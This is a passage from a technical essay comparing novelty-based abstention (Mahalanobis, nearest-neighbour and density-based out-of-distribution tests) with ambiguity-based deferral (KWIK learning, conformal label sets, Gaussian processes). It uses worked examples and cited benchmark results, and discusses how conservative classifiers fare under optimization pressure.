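Finding the smallest region is hard when each input has many measurements, because the number of examples needed to estimate a density generally grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Gao and colleagues avoid estimating the density by aiming for a region nearly as small as the smallest ball that holds the required share, which is still difficult. Their algorithm finds an ellipsoid that holds that share, but its volume can exceed the ball's by a factor of roughly e^√d for d measurements. Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 for 100 measurements. The extra volume doesn't cause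 more false refusals, but it can let more unfamiliar inputs through.

### Three ways to score strangeness

Many familiarity tests use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an input x lies from the average of the training data, relative to how the data vary:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here μ is the average of the training inputs, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together.

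For example, suppose the dogs in a training set have an average height of 50 cm and an average weight of 20 kg, with standard deviations of 10 cm and 5 kg, and a correlation of 0.8 between the two. A dog of 60 cm and 25 kg is one standard deviation above average on both, and its Mahalanobis distance is about 1.05. A dog of 60 cm and 15 kg is also one standard deviation from average on each measurement, but its distance is 3.16, because tall dogs in the data are rarely light. If the data are bell-shaped, 95% of dogs have a distance below 2.45, so the test accepts the first dog and refuses the second. The same test could flag an American tank in sunshine, provided the measurements include both brightness and the shape of the tank.

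The Mahalanobis distance can be misleading when it is measured from a single average. If half the training values lie near 0 and half near 100, their average is 50, so 50 counts as the most familiar value even though no training value is near it. Versions for classifiers reduce this problem by fitting a separate bell-shaped distribution to each category, as Li and colleagues describe.

The *nearest-neighbour distance*, which assumes nothing about the shape of the data, is the distance from the input to the closest training example. Using the k-th closest instead keeps one stray example from making an odd input look familiar. In the two-cluster example, the value 50 has a distance of about 50, so it is clearly strange. However, this score depends on the units. Recording the dogs' heights in millimetres instead of centimetres would make height count for much more, but wouldn't change the Mahalanobis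 distance.

A *density model* is usually a neural network trained to estimate the density directly. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) treat the two distances as stand-ins for density, since an isolated point usually lies where density is low. They also prove that a density threshold is the best test if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space. In general, the best test ranks inputs by the ratio of their density under the unfamiliar distribution to that under the familiar one. If the unfamiliar density is the same everywhere, only the familiar density affects the ranking. However, designers seldom know how the unfamiliar inputs will be spread.

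Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same one. They often rate a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID one. Guessing gives 0.5. Järve and colleagues compared detectors that use the internal features of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.91 against similar collections of photographs and 0.93 against less similar collections, such as handwritten digits and textures. A variant of the Mahalanobis score reached 0.90 and 0.92. On a harder benchmark with 200 categories, the two methods scored 0.82 and 0.83 against similar collections, which means that each ranked the ID image as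 more unusual than the OOD image in more than one pair in six.

### Open-space risk

These tests run alongside a classifier and block some of its inputs. In 2013, Walter Scheirer and colleagues proposed changing what the classifier learns. An ordinary classifier often splits the whole space in two, so its "yes" region can extend indefinitely in directions where there are no training examples. Scheirer and colleagues called the space far from the training examples *open space*, and defined *open-space risk* as the share of the classifier's "yes" region that lies in it. They measured this share within a large ball that contains the training examples, because the volumes could otherwise be infinite. Their learner minimises a weighted sum of this risk and its error on the training data.

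In the interval example, suppose open space is everything between −50 and 50 outside the familiar range of 1 to 12. A classifier that says "yes" to every number below 8.5 gets all three training examples right, but 51 of the 58.5 units in its "yes" region are in open space, so its open-space risk is 87%. The fitted interval from 1.5 to 8.5 also gets all three right, and its risk is zero. Open-space risk only counts "yes" answers, so it would not have penalised the wrong "no" for 50.

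The essay *Ambiguity Detection* independently proposes a similar penalty on the share of all possible inputs that a classifier assigns to any known category. A category would then expand only when enough training examples require it. The essay reports no experiments and leaves open how to measure that share for images, since possible images are far too numerous to sample well.

### What counts as "unlike"

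Critics of familiarity tests object that the result can depend on how the inputs are described. Suppose a training set contains squares with sides spread evenly between 1 and 10 cm. If the test uses side length, all the squares are equally ordinary. If it uses area, large squares are unusual, because those with sides of 9 to 10 cm are spread over 19 square centimetres, while an equal number with sides of 1 to 2 cm are spread over only 3. If it uses the logarithm of the side, small squares are unusual. A density test that refuses the rarest 5% would therefore refuse the largest squares if it used area and the smallest if it used the logarithm.

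Le Lan and Dinh show that this problem remains even with unlimited data and a perfect density model. Describing an input in a different but reversible way preserves all the information about it, so they argue that doing so should not affect whether the input is an outlier. Yet a suitable change of description can give every input the same density, or give inputs almost any densities. They conclude that designers have to state what they already know about which differences matter. Changing units does not affect the Mahalanobis distance, but nonlinear changes, such as taking logarithms, can.

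Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) gave a practical example from image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a density model on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers higher densities than new CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per colour value and the new CIFAR-10 images 3.46, where fewer bits mean higher density. The same thing happened with two other types of density model. However, a model trained on house numbers gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 images.

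One explanation is that the point where a distribution is densest may be unlike typical draws from it. With 3,072 independent bell-curve measurements, as many as there are colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, the density is highest where every measurement is zero, yet almost every random draw lies about 55 units from that point. A plain grey picture may similarly have a high density although nothing like it appears in the training data. A test based on this explanation refuses images whose density is unusually high or unusually low, but it works only sometimes. Bomatter and colleagues found that, with a model trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting house numbers and 0.42 for detecting faces.

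The original failure persists in 2026. Bomatter and colleagues tested a recent type of density model on house numbers and measured an AUROC of 0.105 for plain density, which means the model ranks a familiar image and a house number the wrong way round about nine times in ten. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that many kinds of network give higher densities to simpler images, even within a single collection. Models they trained only on the image to which a fully trained model had given the lowest density still gave simple images higher densities, and ranked the test set much as the fully trained models did. DINOv2 was an exception on CIFAR-10. The failure also seems to depend on the kind of data, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) sets out to explain why it is rare in tables of measurements.

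Several corrections help. Bomatter and colleagues use a model that can recover the random noise from which it would generate a given image. For a familiar image, this noise should look like thousands of independent draws from a bell curve, so they test whether the values have the right spread and whether they form patterns. This raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.946, but it reached only 0.671 for faces. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) distorts each image before computing its density, and distorts it more the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images. This also improves the ranking, though it relies on a separate measure of resemblance.

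Järve and colleagues instead estimated density from a classifier's internal features. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, their method detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.93. On the benchmark with 200 categories, it scored 0.52 against similar photographs, barely better than guessing. They suspect that their density model was too small for that many categories. Valdenegro-Toro writes that OOD detection "is not a solved problem".

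Defenders of novelty-based abstention can reply that the refusal rate on familiar inputs holds however the inputs are described, and that ambiguity-based deferral also depends on the designer's choice of hypotheses. They can also use what they know about causes, as Yudkowsky recommends, and compare burritos by their ingredients instead of their pictures. These replies are fair, but they weaken the original argument. The rule was supposed to protect against dangers nobody had thought of. It can do so only if the description happens to include the features that reveal those dangers, and a description learned from known categories may omit them.

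### Searching inside the accepted region

A machine that makes burritos chooses which burrito to make, so its products are not random draws from the training distribution, and the guarantees about familiar inputs no longer apply to them. Suppose one in a million burritos in the accepted region is dangerous. A machine that picked among them at random would make a dangerous one one time in a million, but a machine that searched for the cheapest might make a dangerous one every time, if whatever makes a burrito dangerous also makes it cheap.

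Yudkowsky himself writes that the central notion of conservatism might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but that it is also possible that a conservative concept "would still include some dangerous instances, if there's enough optimization pressure". Taylor and colleagues describe how this happens with an ordinary classifier. If a machine builds whatever object the classifier most confidently calls a screwdriver, it tends to find odd objects that the negative examples didn't cover. Adding these objects to the training data with correct labels helps only partly, because the retrained classifier mislabels other odd objects.

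Ambiguity-based deferral does better here, at least in theory. Its answers are right even on inputs chosen by a search, as long as one of its hypotheses is correct (realizability). Otherwise, a powerful search might find inputs on which all the hypotheses agree on a wrong answer.

Yudkowsky suggests two remedies. The first is to let the machine propose unusual steps but flag them for a person to check before it acts. He notes that this has the usual problems of relying on human checks. It also wouldn't catch a harmful plan in which every step passes as ordinary. The second is to define conservatism so that it takes the search into account. If only one of the accepted burritos has a special property the machine is looking for, such as an extraordinarily low price, that should make the burrito count as exceptional. But Yudkowsky notes that anything the machine plans is special in at least one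 way, because the machine planned it, so a careless definition could rule out every plan.

A learner could also search less hard for the best action. Taylor and colleagues describe a *quantilizer*, which ranks ordinary actions by their chance of success and picks one at random from the top 1%. If one in a million ordinary actions is dangerous, then at most one in 10,000 of the top 1% is dangerous, even if every dangerous action ranks there. Taylor and colleagues consider the main problem to be finding a source of ordinary actions that is safe to sample from and whose best 1% will usually accomplish the task.

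## The case for running both tests and responding differently

A learner can run both tests, since each stops some errors that the other lets through. In the interval example, only ambiguity-based deferral holds back on 8.5, and only the familiarity rule holds back on 50. People who favour using both usually also want the system to respond differently in each case. If a picture could show a cat or a dog, the system should ask which it is. If the picture shows an aeroplane, that question has no right answer, and the system should report that the picture shows something new.

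### Ambiguity reject and distance reject

The distinction is older than deep learning. Under Chow's rule, a classifier refuses an input when the most likely category isn't likely enough. In the form given in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025), the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a refusal, and the best policy is to refuse whenever the top probability is below 1 − c. If the penalty for a refusal is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 80%.

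This rule does not check whether the input resembles any category at all. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit Dubuisson and Masson with adding that test in 1993. Dubuisson and Masson rejected inputs where the density of the training data was low. They called this "distance reject", as opposed to "ambiguity reject" for inputs that fit several categories. With three categories, their scheme has five outcomes: one of the three labels, "could be any of them" or "none of them". Le Capitaine and Frélicot allow all eight subsets of the labels, so a system can also narrow the choice to A or B.

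In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues call the two kinds ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. They sort systems by how the rejector (the part that decides whether to answer) connects to the predictor:

- A *separated* rejector is a filter in front of the predictor, usually a novelty test.
- A *dependent* rejector uses the predictor's output, such as its confidence or the disagreement within an ensemble. It is only as good as that measure.
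- An *integrated* rejector is part of the predictor, with "refuse" as an extra output. Training the two together can improve both, but it often takes a new learning algorithm, and changing the cost of a refusal can mean retraining everything.

The simplest way to combine two rejectors is to refuse if either one does. That rule isn't enough if the response depends on the reason for refusing, because an unfamiliar input near the boundary between two categories fails both tests. Hendrickx and colleagues note that designers then have to choose the order of the tests. Testing for novelty first seems safer, since it avoids asking whether the aeroplane is a cat or a dog.

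### Noise and disagreement among hypotheses

Ambiguity rejection also covers noise, the doubt that remains where categories overlap. Suppose a classifier gives two patients a 50% chance of having a disease. The records contain hundreds of people with the first patient's measurements, and half of them had the disease, so every hypothesis that fits the records well gives about 50%. The records contain nobody like the second patient, and two hypotheses that fit the records equally well give 100% and 0%. Chow's rule treats the two patients alike, even though one more labelled case like the second would show which hypothesis is right for all later patients of that kind, while one more like the first would change almost nothing.

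*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) separates the two with a quantity called *regret*, which is the learner's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, one that knows the true distribution. The learner expects to be wrong half the time about either patient. The best possible predictor would also be wrong half the time about the first patient, so the regret is zero, but it would always be right about the second, so the regret is 50 percentage points. The paper's rule refuses an input only when the regret exceeds a set threshold.

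In their running example, the two kinds of refusal reject very different inputs. The task is to predict a number y from a number x, and the training values of x follow a bell curve around 0. The variance of the noise in y is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², which is smallest at −8, where there are practically no training examples. A rule that knows the true distribution and refuses when this variance exceeds 1 answers only between about −12.7 and −3.3, so it refuses at 0, in the middle of the data. A regret rule trained on ten examples answers near 0 and refuses at −8.

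A system may still need to hold back because of noise, but it needs a different kind of help. The first patient needs another medical test to provide more information about their case. Similarly, more training data may not reveal which of two meanings a user intended by an unclear instruction, but the user can clarify it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, therefore distinguishes clarification, where the agent asks a question and keeps control, from deferral, where it hands over the decision. It describes work in which an agent questions the user when its uncertainty comes more from ambiguity than from ignorance, and policies that choose between answering, asking and abstaining.

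Such policies need separate estimates of noise and ignorance, which are hard to get. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of nineteen methods, in which researchers found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between learned estimates of the two on standard benchmarks and concluded that both were capturing the same thing. The usual way of scoring selective classifiers doesn't expose the problem. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that refusing noisy inputs also lowers the error rate among answered inputs, so a falling error rate doesn't show that a method has found missing knowledge. The medical results for the disbelief index have the same limitation.

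### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction, which can set the refusal rate of a familiarity test, can also produce both signals from one procedure. The system tries each label and outputs the set of labels that are plausible for the input.

Suppose two species of beetle have average lengths of 10 mm and 14 mm, each with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the designer has set aside 99 beetles of each. To test whether a new beetle could belong to species A, the system counts how many of the 99 A beetles are at least as far from A's average as the new one. It adds one to the count, for the new beetle itself, and divides by 100. The result is a *p-value*, and the system keeps the label if the p-value is above 5%. It then does the same for species B. Typical results would be:

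| New beetle | p-value for A | p-value for B | Label set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 32% | 1% | {A} | answer "A" |
| 12 mm | 32% | 32% | {A, B} | ask "A or B?" |
| 40 mm | 1% | 1% | empty | report something new |

An ordinary classifier given both exact bell curves would also assign A and B roughly equal probabilities at 12 mm. But at 40 mm it would classify the beetle as B with near certainty, because a B beetle of that length, though extremely unlikely, is about a trillion times more likely than an A beetle of that length.

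Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, use this contrast to argue for measuring how typical the input is of each label instead of how probable each label is given the input. Label probabilities must sum to one, so a threshold on them yields an empty set mainly when all labels are about equally likely, which is when the set should contain every label.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It returned an empty label set for all 100 images of random static and all eleven Jackson Pollock paintings. An ordinary classifier assigned seven of the paintings to categories such as "spider web" with more than 50% confidence. But the setting used for the paintings was so strict that the label set contained the correct label for only about half of ordinary ImageNet photographs and was empty for about a quarter.

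Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat the empty set as novelty rejection and the two-label set as ambiguity rejection, and answer only when the set has one label. The 5% cut-off does not directly fix the error rate of those answers. With two labels, an empty set always counts as an error and a full set never does, so

error among answered inputs = (5% − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

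If the two beetle species are equally common, about 2.5% of beetles get the empty set, 46% get both labels and 52% get one. The error rate among beetles that get one label is 2.5/52, or about 4.8%. The cut-off keeps empty sets rare among familiar beetles, but it does not limit how many get both labels.

The two signals are also less distinct than the table suggests. If the designer raised the cut-off from 5% to 35%, the 12 mm beetle would get the empty set, and the system would report an ordinary beetle as something new. Similarly, an ImageNet photograph of brain coral went from several labels to none as Hechtlinger and colleagues made the test stricter. A shortage of examples has the opposite effect. With only ten beetles of each species set aside, no p-value can fall below 1/11, or 9%, so at the 5% cut-off even the 40 mm beetle gets both labels. A two-label set also does not show that hypotheses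 disagree. The species overlap at 12 mm, so measuring the length of more beetles would never separate them at that length.

Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, criticise such sets for judging each category alone. If two categories differ clearly in only one of ten measurements, the other nine can hide the difference, and many inputs get both labels needlessly. Their method, BCOPS, trains a classifier to distinguish each category's examples from a batch of unlabelled new inputs, and keeps a label if the input looks enough like that category compared with the batch. This focuses the test on the measurements that separate the category from the batch, but the system needs the batch before it can answer.

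### When the examples aren't exchangeable

Like the conformal familiarity test, label sets assume exchangeability, but they assume it within each category, so new members of a category must be exchangeable with the old ones. Guan and Tibshirani allow the mix of categories to change and new categories to appear, but they still assume that inputs within each known category are distributed as before.

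Suppose that beetles of species A grow 4 mm longer in a warmer valley, so their lengths match those of species B in the original data. The label set now contains "A" for only 48% of them, instead of 95%, and 49% get the single label "B". The system answers wrongly for that 49% without asking or reporting anything, because a B-sized beetle triggers neither signal.

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested a network on two collections of face photographs. It classified gender correctly in 96.3% of photographs from the first but only 57.7% from the second, where the faces were less uniformly posed. The guarantee also failed on the second collection, because the label sets no longer contained the right label as often as intended. Stricter settings still reduced the number of wrong labels, but left many photographs with no label at all.

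### One budget for both kinds of refusal

Each refusal takes up a reviewer's time, whatever the reason for it. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, therefore set a single limit on the share of inputs that a system may refuse. Within that limit, they minimise a weighted sum of two harms: wrong answers on familiar inputs, and any answers at all on unfamiliar ones. The best rule is to refuse x when

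r(x) + w · g(x) > λ.

Here r(x) is the chance that the classifier's answer would be wrong if the input is familiar, and g(x) is the density of unfamiliar inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. The weight w reflects how harmful it is to answer an unfamiliar input, and λ is set to meet the budget. With w = 0 this is Chow's rule, and with a very large w it is a pure novelty test.

The best rule therefore adds the two doubts together instead of testing them separately. If w = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, an input with a 25% chance of error and g = 1 scores 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so the system refuses it. Two separate tests with the same threshold would accept it, since neither 0.25 nor 0.1 exceeds 0.3. The drawback is that a single score doesn't show which response to give, though a system could report which term contributed more.

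A limit on all refusals can force a system to answer unfamiliar inputs. If it may refuse 100 of every 1,000 inputs and 200 are unfamiliar, it has to answer at least 100 of those. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) instead fix the share of familiar inputs that the system must accept, and derive a rule of the same form. They also prove that no learner can reliably approach the best rule from familiar examples alone, unless it makes assumptions about the data. Both teams suggest learning g from unlabelled inputs collected while the system is in use, which include both familiar and unfamiliar ones.

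In experiments, the results depended heavily on the estimate of g. Narasimhan and colleagues scored methods by their average loss over many refusal rates, with lower scores better. For a classifier trained on small photographs in 100 categories, thresholding confidence alone scored 0.318 when the unfamiliar inputs were house numbers and 0.350 when they were textures. Adding a novelty score computed only from familiar data improved the house-number result to 0.204 but worsened the texture result to 0.461. On ImageNet, the same novelty score helped with five of eight unfamiliar collections, while another did worse than confidence alone on all eight.

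In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each input two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept the input only if it passes both. Keeping the scores separate preserves the reason for each refusal. With the best pair of thresholds, this method can't do worse on their measure than either score alone. The second score helped clearly when unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

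### False refusals add up

The main objection to running two tests is that each one rejects some inputs needlessly. Conformal prediction can cap the needless rejections from a novelty test, as *SCOPE* (2026) does for services built on language models, but that cap doesn't cover the disagreement test.

Suppose each test needlessly refuses 5% of the familiar inputs that the classifier would get right. If the refusals are independent, the two tests together refuse

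1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

For every 1,000 such inputs, people would review about 98 instead of 50. To bring the total back to about 5%, the designer would have to cut each test's rate to 2.5%, and both tests would then miss more of what they should catch. The total is smaller if the tests tend to refuse the same inputs. This is likely in practice, because many scores used in selective classification come from OOD detection, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes. But the more the tests overlap, the fewer errors each one catches that the other misses.

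Running both tests can also make a system withhold many correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. In the interval example, with inputs spread evenly between −50 and 50, a system that answers only when both tests are passed answers 6% of inputs (3 to 7 and 10 to 12), against 44% for ambiguity-based deferral alone. It declines to answer for 50 even if the true concept is a single interval and the unanimous "no" is correct. A designer could avoid this by having the system respond more mildly to a failed novelty test, answering "no" for 50 and adding that it has seen nothing similar. The system would then answer 44% of inputs again, but the warning protects against a wrong unanimous answer only if somebody reads it before acting.

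## How the choice of hypotheses decides whether the rules differ

How often the two rules give different results depends largely on which hypotheses the learner considers. In the interval example, the learner answered "no" for 50 at first, but deferred once its hypotheses also included pairs of intervals. A learner using a familiarity test refuses to answer for 50 in either case.

### Every function or only one

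If the learner considers every possible function from inputs to answers, the functions that fit the data disagree about every unseen input. Changing such a function's answer for one unseen input gives another function that fits equally well, because no training example involves that input. A learner using ambiguity-based deferral therefore answers only where it already has the label. This is stricter than any ordinary familiarity test, since the learner refuses even an input that differs only slightly from a training example.

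The owner of the bar with ten regular patrons would be in this position if she considered every possible rule for which groups fight. After she had seen 1,000 of the 1,024 possible groups, about 17 million rules (2^24) would still fit. For each of the 24 unseen groups, exactly half of those rules would predict a fight, so she couldn't make an informed guess. In the KWIK paper, Li and colleagues call this kind of learner the memorization algorithm.

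A learner that considers only one function never defers, because it has no other hypothesis that could disagree. All its answers are correct if the function is right, but if the function is wrong, the learner never asks the question that would reveal the mistake.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, imagine a learner with two hypotheses that give different answers for every input. Once the data have ruled one out, the learner has no doubt about any input, including those quite unlike the data. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that disagreement among hypotheses has no built-in connection to unfamiliarity.

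The rules differ usefully between these extremes, where the learner's assumptions let it infer some things about unseen inputs from seen ones, but not everything.

### A linear example without noise

A linear function multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds the results, as a café bill does with quantities and prices. Suppose a learner has seen that one coffee, written (1,0), costs 3 and one sandwich, (0,1), costs 5. The only linear function that fits has weights of 3 and 5, so the bill for 100 coffees and 200 sandwiches must be 3 × 100 + 5 × 200 = 1,300. But (100,200) is about 223 units from the nearest training example, while the two training examples are only 1.4 units apart, so a learner using a nearest-neighbour test would refuse to answer.

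Now suppose the café also sells saffron by the kilogram, and the learner has seen only (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). The order (1,1,0.1) is about one unit from each of them, but its bill is 8 plus a tenth of the saffron price, which the learner doesn't know. At 10 per kilogram the total is 9, and at 5,000 it is 508. The learner can still answer 1,300 for (100,200,0). A thousand more bills without saffron would not determine the bill for (1,1,0.1).

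A rough range for the price of saffron would be enough for the learner to answer, because KWIK learning lets an answer be off by a set tolerance. If saffron costs between 0 and 20 per kilogram, the bill is between 8 and 10, so a learner with a tolerance of 1 can answer 9.

Khani and colleagues prove the general rule behind their "area of Ohio" example: the consistent linear functions agree on an input exactly when it is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, with subtraction allowed. The proof has two halves:

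1. If x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, every consistent function gives the answer a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …, where y₁, y₂ and so on are the training answers.
2. Otherwise, x extends partly in a direction at right angles to all the training inputs. Changing the weights along that direction leaves every training answer the same but changes the answer for x.

Whether the learner defers does not depend on how far an input is from earlier ones. Each "I don't know" also adds a direction that earlier inputs did not span, so a learner with d unknown weights defers at most d times.

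Li and colleagues use a route-finding problem to show how this helps a learner that acts. An agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three routes. It knows three measurements of every road segment, and a segment's cost is a linear function of them with unknown weights. On its first trip it takes the middle route, where segments measuring (1,1,1) cost 3 and one measuring (1,0,0) costs 1. Ordinary regression might fit these costs with weights of 1, 1 and 1. The middle route would then seem cheapest, at 13 against 14 for each of the others, and the agent would keep taking it forever, even though the top route actually costs 12. A KWIK learner can work out that an unseen segment measuring (0,1,1) costs 3 − 1 = 2, which is enough to rule out the bottom route without trying it. It can't work out the cost of (0,0,1) on the top route, so it tries that route next and finds that it is cheaper.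 An agent that avoided all unseen segments would never have left the middle route.

### A linear example with noise

When each training answer includes some random error, the examples no longer fix the weights exactly. The usual estimate is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squared errors, but many similar weights fit nearly as well. The resulting uncertainty about the answer for a new input x has

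variance = σ² · xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and X is a table with one training input per row. If the inputs are centred, so that their average is zero, XᵀX is about n times their covariance matrix, where n is the number of examples. This gives

variance ≈ σ² · D(x)² / n,

where D(x) is the Mahalanobis distance, the same score that many familiarity tests use. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an exact version for models with a constant term, in which D²/n becomes 1/n + D²/(n − 1).

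Statisticians call the quantity that multiplies σ² *leverage*. As *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) notes, leverage and Mahalanobis distance always rise and fall together. For any one training set, then, the two rules rank inputs in the same order. They respond differently to more data, though. The table gives the standard deviation of the answer as a multiple of the noise:

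| Mahalanobis distance | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If the learner defers when this figure exceeds 0.5, it answers up to a distance of 5 with 100 examples, 50 with 10,000 and 500 with a million. A familiarity test that accepts 95% of bell-shaped data with two measurements per example accepts inputs up to a distance of 2.45, however many examples there are. The two limits are equal at about 24 examples, and with fewer, ambiguity-based deferral is the stricter rule.

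More data help only in directions in which the training inputs vary. If no order ever includes saffron, its price stays unknown. If the amount of saffron varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 kg, an order that is average except for an extra 0.1 kg of saffron has a distance of 10. With 10,000 bills, the learner can predict that order's price to within about a tenth of the noise.

Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, built a KWIK learner for this noisy problem. It adds one made-up example for each weight so that the estimate is always unique. It measures how much these examples could still affect the answer by the length of Qx, where Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹ and I is the identity matrix, and defers unless that length is below a threshold α.

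The diagonal entries of Q add up to d at the start and stay above zero. Each deferral lowers their sum by at least α²/2, so there can be at most 2d/α² deferrals. With one weight and a threshold of 0.1, the limit is 200. If every input is 1, the learner defers ten times and then always answers. The theorem requires inputs of length at most 1. Without this requirement, the environment could keep supplying inputs so far from the origin that even a tiny uncertainty about the weights mattered. With noise, therefore, distance matters again, but less as examples accumulate.

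In their 2025 critique of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, Li and colleagues treat this fading of disagreement as a defect. They argue that if disagreement measured whether inputs were OOD, its disappearance would imply that no OOD inputs existed. This is a good objection to using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. It is weaker against ambiguity-based deferral, which depends only on whether the data determine the answer, although it has more force when the correct label is one the learner has never seen.

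### Gaussian processes

With some sets of hypotheses, distant inputs stay ambiguous even when there are a great many examples. A *Gaussian process* assigns probabilities to a very large set of functions. The designer chooses a *kernel*, k(x, x′), which specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs vary together. A common choice, the RBF kernel, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and l, the *length scale*, sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

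Before any data arrive, the variance of the function's value is 1 everywhere. After one noise-free example, the variance at distance r from it is 1 − exp(−r²/l²), where l is the length scale. This is 0 at the example itself, 0.22 at half a length scale, 0.63 at one and 0.98 at two. At three length scales it is 0.9999, almost what it was before any data. Repeating the measurement a million times at the same place would not change this, because the value there has almost no correlation with the value three length scales away.

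With many examples, the variance is 1 minus a weighted sum of the kernel's values between x and the training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning point out that this sum resembles a standard estimate of the density of the training data, so the variance is roughly a constant minus the density. Deferring where the variance is high is then a familiarity test based on density. The length scale l determines how far an input can be from the training data and still count as familiar. With a single training example, an input at distance 3 from it has a variance of 0.9999 if l = 1 and 0.0009 if l = 100.

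This link can fail with other kernels. D'Angelo and Henning took data with a known repeating pattern and compared the RBF kernel with one that allows only functions with that period. The periodic kernel's uncertainty stayed low arbitrarily far from the data, because every function it allows repeats the cycle seen in the data. It also predicted better, with an average squared error of 0.014 on held-out data, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel. This is a small one-dimensional example, but they argue that, in general, knowledge that improves predictions can remove the uncertainty that would have flagged unfamiliar inputs.

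Designers of neural networks seldom choose their hypotheses this explicitly. D'Angelo and Henning studied extremely wide networks of a common type, which behave like Gaussian processes, and found that the networks' uncertainty did not follow the density of the data. After training on handwritten digits, one such network had lower uncertainty for a picture of clothing than for a new digit, although these were the most extreme cases in each collection. In another test, they gave the same network two prior distributions over its weights. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty differed enormously, so a good fit was not enough to tell which version's uncertainty to trust.

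### Whether to rely on the assumptions

Supporters of ambiguity-based deferral conclude that learning consists of making assumptions. A learner that assumes nothing can't infer anything about an unseen input, however close it is to the data. Answering familiar inputs also requires an assumption, usually that the correct answer changes little over short distances. Using an RBF kernel involves much the same assumption.

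Rocha, Dutra and colleagues similarly argue in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) that what the data leave undetermined always depends on the set of hypotheses. They tested this on a pattern of waves around a central point. A model that had recovered the exact law could determine the answers to 56.3% of distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on those queries, and distance-based scores rated the same queries the most uncertain. The test suited the exact model because the data came from a law it could represent.

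Critics reply that a guarantee depends on its assumptions. The bill for (100,200) is certain to be 1,300 only if the café gives no discounts. If it takes 10% off orders of more than 50 items, the bill is 1,170, and the two training bills are just as consistent with this discount. The familiarity rule would have refused that order and accepted one coffee with one sandwich, where this discount makes no difference. If the learner also considers discounts, it defers on the large order, but if a discount might start at two items, it has to defer on the small one too.

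The critics' position is stronger for complicated problems. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists or linear functions with few weights, and that such sets are unlikely to contain the truth about human preferences. They add that Szita and Szepesvári's version doesn't assume realizability, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of weights, even for linear functions. A café owner can confirm that there are no discounts, which makes 1,300 a safe answer, but the designer of a neural network usually can't make a comparable check of which functions the network tends to learn far from its data.

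## Unfamiliar inputs on which every hypothesis agrees

If realizability holds, an answer on which every hypothesis agrees is right even for an unfamiliar input, such as the café order for 100 coffees and 200 sandwiches. But requiring strict unanimity can stop a learner from answering even ordinary inputs, as in the example of the straight lines and the two arcs.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed that a learner can answer nearly all familiar inputs and still make few mistakes on unfamiliar ones. This requires accepting a small error rate and letting the learner see the new inputs, without labels, before it decides which to refuse.

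In one of their examples, a learner's training numbers all lie outside the interval it is trying to learn. If it answers only when every hypothesis agrees, it can't answer for any new number. But the true interval contains no training number, so it must fit inside a single gap between neighbouring ones (or beyond the last one on either side). The learner can therefore count the new inputs in each gap, refuse to answer in any gap that holds more than, say, ten, and answer "no" everywhere else. It makes at most ten mistakes, even though it never finds out where the interval is.

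### Errors on new inputs, refusals on familiar ones

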